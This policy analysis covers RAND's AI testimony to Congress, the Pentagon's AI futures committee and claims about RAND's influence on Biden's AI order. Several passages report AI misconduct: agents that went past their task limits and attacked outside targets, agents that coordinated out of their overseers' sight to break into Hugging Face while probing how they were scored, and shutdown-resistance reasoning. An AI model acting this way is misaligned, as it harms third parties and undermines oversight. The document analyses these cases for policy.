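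This problem doesn't require AGI, because a model that was very good at hacking and poor at everything else would be enough to cause it. It also complicates the advice to adopt AI widely, since wide use gives more people access to capable models.

Fourth, an AGI might be autonomous enough to count as an actor in world affairs. Mitre imagined one that could "break out of the box" and operate across the internet. It might be misaligned, acting against the intentions of its designers or operators. In the extreme case, which he called loss of control, its objectives would give it a reason to resist being turned off.

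Suppose an operator tells an AI to keep a computer network running. The AI can't do that once someone has turned it off, so if it plans far enough ahead and pursues only that task, it will treat the off switch as an obstacle. The same reasoning applies to almost any task, and it doesn't require the AI to be hostile or have feelings. It does assume that the system plans that well and that its training hasn't given it a stronger tendency to accept being stopped. Mitre offered no evidence for either assumption. His source for the argument was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023.

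If Mitre was right about loss of control, it also affects his first two problems. A wonder weapon gives its owner no advantage if the owner can't control it, and an uncontrolled AGI could do the most damage to the military that had adopted it most thoroughly.

The last problem was instability. Countries and companies racing towards AGI might start the conflict they hoped to deter, because a government may attack first if it thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon. Mitre said that perceptions of AGI "could become as critical as the technology itself". This danger could therefore arise even if AGI proved impossible. It also grows if a government believes in wonder weapons, the first problem, because it then has more to fear from a foreign laboratory.

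### What Mitre told the senators

The written statement makes no specific recommendations beyond planning, though it suggests using the five problems to judge the next National Defense Strategy. The recommendations came in Mitre's first answer. Senator Rounds said the country couldn't slow down, or its competitors would pull ahead, and asked how it could keep the dangers in mind. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, Mitre "wholeheartedly" agreed that the United States should stay at the forefront, and then named three tasks:

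1. National security officials should understand the current technology, because private companies are developing it and could surprise them.
2. The government should look for military uses, including "potential pathways to wonder weapon", and let operators experiment with the systems.
3. It should make plans for contingencies, such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

RAND later joined this answer to the five problems in a video on its page for the testimony.

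Mitre didn't discuss how the second task could make the fifth problem worse. If China learned that the Pentagon was looking for a route to a wonder weapon, it would have good reason to speed up its own search.

The third task is RAND's clearest request to Congress about loss of control, and it covers how to respond after control is lost. A useful plan would specify whom the company must call, who may order a data centre to disconnect, and how the US government would persuade another government that an escaped American AI was not an American attack. Mitre did not repeat the 2023 requests for compulsory tests or a power to hold models back, measures that might have made such an emergency less likely.

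Senator Rosen asked Mitre how to develop guardrails and benchmarks without stifling innovation. Mitre said that companies release models with "no user manual", and that the government therefore needs benchmarks to show what each model can do in cyberattack, cyberdefence, and helping nonexperts design a pathogen. He said "I defer to Government" on whether to regulate any risks that emerged. Two years earlier, Matheny had told another Armed Services hearing that the country needed a licensing regime.

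The two company witnesses were more interested in present-day AI. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, which sells labelled data for training models, said that the Pentagon had not launched a new AI programme in nearly a decade. He wanted the Pentagon to aim for "agentic warfare" within five years, with AI agents doing much of a headquarters' routine staff work while officers supervised. He also said that China had spent at least $1.2 billion on labelling data in the previous year, while the United States had spent less than $100 million. Scale would gain if Congress tried to close that gap.

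David Ferris of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, asked for simpler purchasing rules and smaller models built for particular jobs. He suggested raising the $250,000 limit on purchases that contracting officers can make without a competition, at least for urgent AI needs. Neither he nor Tadross discussed AGI or machines that resist being turned off at the hearing.

Tadross and Ferris improved on Mitre's advice about benchmarks. Tadross said that many models score abnormally high because they were trained on the tests, so his company writes new ones that no model has been trained on. Ferris agreed that companies can game public benchmarks. A government that relied on published tests to warn it about AGI might therefore measure how well a model remembers the tests instead of how capable it is.

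Rounds also asked how closely people should supervise automated weapons. A ship may have less than a minute to stop a missile, and some existing defences fire automatically once someone has armed them. Tadross answered that those systems follow clear triggers, and that an AI doing the same job would need more evaluation. Mitre asked whether the department could cut off a model that was breaking out into the wider cyber world, and whether it would need "kill switches". A kill switch works only if the model can't disable it and someone notices the problem in time.

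Rosen went further than any of the witnesses. She asked why people shouldn't "create a grand video game and save lives" if they were to leave the decisions to machines.

Before the hearing ended, Mitre told Rounds that the Pentagon's main weakness was failing to anticipate where AI would be in a couple of years. He said officials and AI developers spoke only in "ad hoc cases" and had no regular place for classified conversations.

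The Washington Times (2025) led its report the next day with wonder weapons. It also quoted the passage on misalignment that Mitre had included in his written testimony but left out of his opening remarks.

### What happened in 2026

Mitre's claims about cyberattacks look stronger after 2026. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for cyber capability in February. In September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at "Critical", the next level up. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserves that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The seven months between the two is a short time for a defence ministry to adapt, which fits Mitre's warning about sudden change.

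Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Astra, which matters because a company's rating of its own model is not independent evidence. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that models were improving quickly at its cyber tasks. Its September results, which The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, are more troubling. A pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

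The model carried out the attack against the limits of its task, so these results are evidence about its obedience as well as its skill. But the institute had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, and no real system was at risk. OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The results show what the model may do without those protections, and are weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could make it do.

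None of this amounts to a wonder weapon. A splendid first strike would have to disable nearly all of an enemy's cyber forces at once, and nobody has publicly shown that Astra could do that. But Mitre was right that the capability might first appear at a private company.

The best test of his fourth problem came by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

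"Break out of the box" fairly describes the incident. The agents were misaligned in Mitre's sense, because they tried to understand the test better by means their operators had not intended. The incident falls short of his extreme case because, as far as METR could tell, the agents were not trying to secure their own survival, and OpenAI moved to contain them when it found out. OpenAI had also given them a hacking test, so the incident is evidence of poor containment as much as of independent agency.

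OpenAI's delay in discovering its agents' role should worry planners most. According to its technical report on the incident, the attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI could have shut the agents down, but it did not establish that they were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended. The incident is good support for Mitre's request for contingency plans, and the agents involved were less capable than the AGI he described.

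### The Pentagon's AI futures committee

On July 31, 2025, four months after Mitre's hearing, Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an AGI steering committee in the Pentagon. Congress included a version with several changes in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18. The enacted section appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

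| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical |
| Human override of AI | Not mentioned | Part of the strategy the committee must write |
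| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |
| Public report due | January 31, 2027 | January 31, 2027 |
| End date | December 31, 2027 | December 31, 2027 |

The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, several undersecretaries, and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The committee must forecast how AI might develop, assess what adversaries are doing, and write a strategy for using advanced AI and defending against it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) noted that the strategy must consider how commanders keep oversight when they use AI.

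As Lawfare pointed out, the law mentions AGI but doesn't define it. The committee must make policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. This avoids arguments over whether a particular model counts as AGI and keeps the committee focused on future systems. Read literally, though, this wording would mean the policy stopped covering a system as soon as somebody built it.

A more serious gap is that the committee's duties cover only AI that the Pentagon uses and AI that adversaries might use against the United States. They don't cover an American company losing control of its own AI, as in the Hugging Face attack, when one company's agents broke into another company during a private test. Mitre had asked what the whole US government would do, but section 1535 doesn't make anyone responsible for answering that.

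It's also unclear how much the committee has done. The law required the Pentagon to set it up by April 1, 2026. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by June 30 that it existed or had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, so this is weak evidence of inaction. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a briefing on the department's plans, which may have helped keep officials' attention on the committee.

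Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already written, in a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Mitre also wanted to stay ahead, but he listed imperfect alignment as his fourth problem. A committee of Hegseth's subordinates may find it hard to argue for more caution than he wants.

Two other sections of the 2026 law resemble Mitre's advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1534 creates a task force on isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI, and section 1533 requires a standard way of assessing models. The assessment framework isn't due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028. The law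 defines a major system as one in operational use with at least 500 users a year in the department. The most powerful new model could therefore go unassessed if only a few dozen people in a research office used it.

### The next defence bill

The fiscal 2027 bill focuses more on agents than on AGI. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the version it approved in June lists security standards for AI agents, a central record of incidents, and legal standards for human judgment over autonomous weapons. Its AI section doesn't mention AGI or the steering committee. The bill would also have the Pentagon deploy agents "at scale and speed". Liang (2026) observed in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the senators largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons while insisting on human responsibility.

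These steps are modest, but agents caused the trouble in 2026. Setting up an incident record before the next escape would help investigators more than another forecast of AGI.

The full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Democrats then won control of both chambers from January in the midterm elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. There was still no final law in early December.

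Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts to find out why and advise Congress. This is closer to Mitre's contingency planning than much of the Pentagon committee's required work, although a caucus can't order anyone to shut down a system.

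### Did the committee come from Mitre's hearing?

Rounds chaired the hearing, heard Mitre say that the department wasn't anticipating future AI, and introduced a bill on that subject four months later. The sequence makes some influence plausible, but neither his bill nor section 1535 mentions RAND or the hearing.

Rounds was also interested in AGI before he heard Mitre testify. In May 2024, he and three other senators published a policy roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which asked congressional committees to define AGI and work out how likely and how dangerous it was. Other groups also wanted section 1535, and the advocacy group ARI counts it as a success in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

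The language on human override is the part of the law closest to Mitre's remarks about kill switches, but it wasn't in Rounds's bill. Someone added it between July and December. Even if Mitre's testimony inspired the committee through Rounds, it probably didn't inspire that language through him.

AGORA lists section 1535 as proposed on March 14, 2025, eleven days before Mitre testified. That appears to be the date of an unrelated bill that Congress later used to pass the defence act.

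### Is planning for AGI a distraction?

Critics of the committee argue that it will take attention away from existing AI. Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness*, which presents competing opinions side by side, includes the view that pursuing AGI is "a dangerous distraction" from America's real competitive edge.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made a fuller case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to restructure around a new technology. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful basis for policy and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of accidents and misuse. They share the premise of Mitre's second problem, that adoption matters more than invention, but infer from it that there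 will be time to adapt.

The events of 2026 count against part of this, because an AI agent can break into a company even if that company is slow to adopt AI. They also support the call for resilience, since better isolation and monitoring would have helped with the Hugging Face attack whatever anyone believed about AGI.

Mitre replied to the sceptics that nobody can rule AGI out and that the stakes are very high. Even someone who thinks AGI unlikely could accept this argument, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the committee uses $5 million worth of officials' time, and a serious loss of control would do $100 billion of damage. The committee then pays for itself if it reduces the probability of that disaster by $5 million ÷ $100 billion, or one in 20,000.

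Such calculations can justify a committee on almost any imaginable disaster, but the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs has limited time, and work on AGI would take some of it away from missile stocks or Taiwan. The argument for AGI planning is therefore stronger where the work would also help with existing systems. For example, knowing whom to call when agents escape from a test is useful even if no one ever builds AGI.

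The calculation also leaves out any harm from planning, which is fair for only some of Mitre's advice. A procedure for disconnecting a runaway system costs little and threatens nobody, but a search for wonder weapons could cost billions, and rivals would respond to it if Mitre was right about instability.

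## Did the testimony shape policy, or did RAND's influence run through other channels?

On September 13, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting Biden's Executive Order 14110. He also wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

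The second claim is easy to check, because both texts are public.

| Alstott's recommendation | Nearest provision in the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report and secure large clusters, and check their customers | 4.2: owners report clusters; Commerce proposes checks on foreign customers | Reporting adopted with a higher threshold; checks weakened; security absent |
| Protect frontier models from theft | 4.2: developers describe their security | Weakened |
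| Assess models independently, with a power to hold them back | 4.2: developers report their own red-team results | Weakened; the power is absent |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | 8(b): a programme to track clinical errors involving AI | Absent outside health care |
| Make sellers of gene synthesis check customers | 4.4: standards for customer screening, applied through research grants | Weakened |
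| Screen synthetic DNA above a set length | 4.4: a screening framework, applied through research grants | Weakened; no length given |

Cruz was right about most of the topics but not about the substance. Five of the six topics appear in the order, but Biden adopted only part of one recommendation roughly as Alstott had asked. The order omits the safe harbour for companies like OpenAI. A programme for hospital errors wouldn't protect a developer that discovers its model can write malware.

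Cruz also described section 4 of the order as a plan to control speech, but none of Alstott's six recommendations concerns speech. The provision closest to his description is section 4.5, in which Biden told officials to study ways to label machine-generated content and to write guidance on labelling the government's own material. Matheny, another RAND witness, had recommended watermarks to senators in March 2023, so his testimony fits that part of Cruz's argument better than Alstott's does.

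### What would count as evidence of influence

In 2023, many people in Washington wanted the government to monitor the most powerful AI models, so an order that did so would have resembled RAND's advice whoever wrote it. Unusual details common to both are better evidence of RAND's influence than shared aims, because they are less likely to have arisen independently.

Even with proof that RAND wrote a provision, we would need some reason to think officials would have acted differently without RAND before concluding that it caused the policy.

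The most distinctive similarities between RAND's testimony and the executive order are the threshold of 10^26 operations and the use of the Defense Production Act. Matheny proposed using the act in April 2023 and gave the threshold in June. Alstott repeated the threshold but didn't mention the act. Cruz didn't include Matheny's statements in his comparison.

Someone who wanted a round number that spared existing models but covered the next generation would probably have chosen 10^26 operations independently of RAND. Alstott described that figure as several times more than anyone had used to train an AI system, and outside estimates for GPT-4, the leading model of the time, were around 2 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, and 10^27 might have covered nothing for years.

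The use of the Defense Production Act is stronger evidence of Matheny's influence, since few people would think of regulating AI with a Korean War industrial law. But White House lawyers knew the law well and could have thought of it without him. Biden had used it in 2022 to address a baby formula shortage, and the Commerce Department already used it to survey industry.

The order also contains ideas that aren't in Matheny's or Alstott's written recommendations. Its definition of a dual-use model, as published in the Federal Register, includes models that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies also had to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself or spread. These provisions address loss of control, which RAND's witnesses barely discussed in 2023. Whoever wrote them drew on more than the hearing transcripts, but could still have worked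 at RAND.

### The reported drafts

Cruz took his account of RAND's role mainly from a December 2023 Politico article. According to his letter, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny "openly admitted" that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND had a larger role, and that its senior information scientist and other staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4. Alstott had given senators that job title when he testified, so Cruz was presumably referring to him.

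In 2025, a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. The spokesperson said RAND's researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO" at policymakers' request.

These accounts conflict less than they seem. Matheny could have told people about his colleagues' work without doing any of it himself. RAND doesn't deny that its staff helped, and "technical expertise and analysis" could include written text. The disagreement is about how much RAND's staff wrote and how much of it stayed in the final version.

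Section 4 leaves out the compulsory security rules and the power to hold back models that Alstott had recommended. If he drafted the section along the lines of his testimony, officials removed them. Or he may have left them out himself, knowing that the president lacked the legal authority to impose them. In the first case RAND supplied ideas that the White House cut down, and in the second it supplied expert help with a policy that others had chosen. The published accounts don't show which is closer to the truth.

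RAND said that policymakers had asked for its help. If officials had already decided to write an order, RAND's staff probably affected how the government would regulate AI more than whether it would. That could still be a lot of influence, because a person who chooses a reporting threshold can decide which companies have to report.

### Hearings and former colleagues

Alstott's testimony came too late to start work on the executive order, because the White House had announced on July 21, 2023, two months before his hearing, that it was developing one. Biden signed the order 41 days after the hearing, so officials would have needed to be clearing the text with many departments by the time Alstott testified. The testimony could have prompted late changes, but if Alstott was already sending drafts to the White House, it is hard to see why he would have needed a Senate hearing to suggest them.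 His statement may have been the public version of advice he was giving privately.

Matheny's statements in April and June came early enough to have had more effect. But he and Alstott had both worked at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and presumably still knew people there.

The testimony is more likely to have influenced Congress. Romney's licensing framework and the bill he later sponsored with Hassan resembled Alstott's plan, and Romney had told the witnesses how much help he needed with the subject, so their answers may well have mattered. This is the hearing's most plausible effect, but the bill never became law, while the order that RAND privately helped with took effect.

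Matheny had thought about these private channels for years. In 2017 he spoke at a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Matheny said there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in government jobs, and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. He also recommended working for contractors and think tanks that advise the government.

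An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had since placed people who shared his fears about AI throughout the government and its contractors. RAND replied that Matheny valued a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service, and that existential threat was "not the lens" through which it approached AI. The speech is good evidence that Matheny hoped to influence policy through staff, which is normal for a think tank, but it doesn't show that any particular official changed the order.

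Some evidence of how these networks worked comes from before the hearings. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported that Matheny had hired Ben Buchanan for the White House from the Georgetown centre that Matheny had founded. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, so Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan and the government reimbursed it each month.

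This happened between March 2021 and June 2022, when Matheny was an official himself, so it isn't evidence of what RAND did in 2023. But it helps explain how Buchanan, who might later have asked RAND for help, came to work in government. By January 2024 he was the White House's special adviser on AI, and he may have worked on the order. He told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

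RAND's advice on chips may resemble the government's policy only because some of the same people were behind both. The policy came before the testimony. Buchanan helped design the export controls of October 2022, and by the time Matheny defended them before the Senate in April 2023, he had hired Buchanan. Matheny's White House job covered technology and national security, so he may have worked on the controls himself before he left.

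### Others had the same ideas

In its March 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and for NIST to provide standards and tools for judging whether AI systems were trustworthy. Matheny recommended similar things in 2023. But he had been a member of the commission since 2018, according to ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, so the commission isn't really an independent source of his ideas.

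AI companies' promises to the White House are a better alternative explanation for the order. On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights and to share information about risks with one another and the government. Eight more companies signed up that September, a week before Alstott testified, and Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

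These promises, made two months before Alstott's hearing, include much of what he recommended on security, assessment and information sharing. The reporting rules in section 4.2 look like a natural next step, since officials who have asked companies to test and protect their models will want to know whether the companies are doing so. On security, the companies had promised more than the order later required.

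But the promises came after Matheny's testimony in the spring, and RAND staff may have spoken to officials before July. The promises are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that Alstott's testimony shaped the order than against RAND's influence in general.

Other people made similar proposals that spring. In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had called for the six-month pause, asked for outside audits of AI systems and regulated access to large amounts of computing power. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. Someone much more famous than Alstott therefore already supported the idea of independent approval.

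The recommendations on DNA had an even longer history. The federal health department published guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010 and finished revising it in October 2023, shortly before Biden signed the order. The revised guidance included the 50-letter length that Alstott had suggested, but delayed it until 2026. In section 4.4 of the order, Biden told officials to build on existing government guidance where appropriate. The main new step was to make research funding depend on that guidance. Customer checks at cloud companies dated back to Trump's order of January 2021.

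The administration also had plenty of AI policy of its own. In the order, Biden cited his *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The order also covered visas for foreign researchers, housing discrimination, patents, medical care and the effects of AI on workers. RAND's witnesses had little or nothing to do with most of this. If RAND had an outsized role, it was in a few subsections, though these included some of the most important duties the order placed on private companies.

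Later events suggest that worries about a powerful new model can be enough to move even a hostile administration towards something like RAND's advice. According to Fortune (2026), national security concerns drove the Trump administration's turn towards AI oversight in May 2026. RAND may also have had some influence, because it was still offering its analysis to Trump's officials, including work on AI evaluations and biosecurity.

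### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Cruz also accused RAND of a conflict of interest. He pointed to $16 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023), and another $10.5 million that October, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Matheny could spend both grants at his discretion. He used the first for a technology policy training programme and a research fund to provide information to policymakers. The second also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China.

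The $16 million in gifts mattered more than its share of RAND's revenue suggests. It was less than 5 percent of one year's revenue, which Schneider put at over $350 million in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. But most of RAND's clients pay for answers to their own questions, and Matheny told Schneider that RAND's more flexible money came from foundations and some especially ambitious government projects. A fairly small gift could therefore have a large effect on the subjects he wanted to expand.

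The funding continued after the order. Open Philanthropy lists gifts of $2.5 million and $5 million in 2024, and another of $6 million for a technology and security policy centre. Cruz identified Alstott as the director of a RAND centre with almost the same name. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) lists a further $2.5 million in May 2025. With the 2023 gifts, the total is $32 million.

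Only the first gift came before Alstott's hearing. The second came in the same month as the order. The timing alone is poor evidence that the gift was an agreed reward, especially since large grants usually take a while to arrange.

Open Philanthropy was also funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to a Politico report that Lazzaro (2023) summarised two weeks before Biden signed the order. Cruz connected this funding to RAND through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed such fellows, including some at RAND. He wrote that Matheny sat on Horizon's board.

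Matheny told Schneider that fellows in RAND's own technology fellowship could choose how to spend about 80 percent of their time and spent the rest on analysis for policymakers, which might bring them into contact with an assistant secretary of defence or state. This may influence policy more effectively than a five-minute statement to a committee, because an official can ask a fellow follow-up questions for months.

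### Matheny's seat at Anthropic

Matheny was also one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the AI company's directors. Anthropic announced their names on September 19, 2023, the day Alstott testified. Trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Cruz wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was still a member, but Anthropic says he stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Resigning was sensible, but the same potential conflict existed in October 2023, when Matheny still held the seat and Biden signed an order that would affect Anthropic directly. This makes RAND's statement that he played no part in the order more important.

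Cruz made weaker claims about RAND's other links to the industry. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but the money went from the donors to the companies. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million in 2017. Cruz also mentioned Tasha McCauley, a part-time RAND researcher who had sat on OpenAI's board. She left the board after voting to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, so she is an unlikely example of a company's influence over RAND.

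Moskovitz's investment is a more reasonable concern. His stake in Anthropic had reportedly grown to about $500 million by the time he moved it to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. An investor in a leading company might benefit from rules that smaller competitors struggle to meet. But Alstott's proposals were an unlikely way to make money from Anthropic, because they would have let the government stop the company from releasing its main product and would not have applied to firms too small to train a frontier model.

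The Washington Examiner noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. This fits Matheny's career, since he was urging people concerned about catastrophic risks to join the government four years before Anthropic existed. That is a good answer to the claim that Open Philanthropy bought his opinions, but a weaker one to the worry that rich donors decide whose opinions get heard. Plenty of people had views about AI in 2023, including the civil rights experts who testified beside Matheny, but few received millions of dollars to train fellows and prepare research for policymakers.

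### Disclosure and quality

RAND says it avoids conflicts of interest through staff training, checks on projects and mandatory disclosure, and that it names the funders of its published research. These are useful protections, but Alstott's testimony wasn't a research publication. His written statement describes the disclosure policy in a footnote but doesn't mention Open Philanthropy, though a senator could have found the April gift on the funder's website.

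Matheny told Schneider that sponsors "own the question" and RAND owns the results, and that RAND persuades sponsors to change the question perhaps a third of the time. A chief executive will say that his organisation is independent, so RAND's published work is better evidence of its independence. Its January 2024 experiment on biological attacks undercut what Alstott had told the Senate four months earlier. An organisation that only wanted to please a donor worried about AI would have had little reason to publish that result.

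This evidence covers RAND's research better than its private advice. Other experts could read and criticise the experiment, as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* did, but not a draft sent to the White House.

Democrats as well as Republicans had concerns about the quality of AI safety research. On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute. The six included Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, who had heard Matheny testify in June. The group worried about how the institute would fund outside research, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023). They wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not been improved in response to expert criticism.

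The members asked for a briefing on how NIST would choose its partners and said NIST should hold those partners to the usual scientific standards. In the passages that Rep. Valerie Foushee's office published in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), they also warned NIST not to rush, because good tests for successive language models could take years to develop. These passages criticise the field in general, without mentioning RAND or accusing anyone of corruption. But the criticism applies fairly well to Alstott's unsourced claim about biological attacks.

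### The records that could settle it

Cruz requested most of the evidence that would show how much RAND shaped policy. His five requests, listed in Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*, included information about RAND's meetings with federal employees between June 1 and November 1, 2023, and the documents it had given the government since January 2021. Dated drafts would show whether the White House had the 10^26 threshold before RAND sent it, and which of RAND's suggestions officials rejected.

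He also asked which RAND staff had received pay from another organisation for their work. The answer matters to the conflict-of-interest charge. The government pays RAND for advice, so a RAND researcher who helps officials under a federal contract is doing an ordinary job. If Open Philanthropy's gifts paid for the work, a private donor was covering part of the cost of writing a presidential order. That wouldn't make the advice wrong, but the public would have good reason to want to know.

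As the senior member of the minority party, Cruz couldn't issue a subpoena on his own. He became chairman of the committee in January 2025, the same month Trump revoked the order.

Some of the records may come out anyway. The public can request Biden's White House papers starting in January 2030, although he can keep confidential advice closed until 2037. The Office of Science and Technology Policy is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which the Washington Examiner used to get documents on Buchanan's hiring. If RAND staff sent drafts there, a journalist could already request them.
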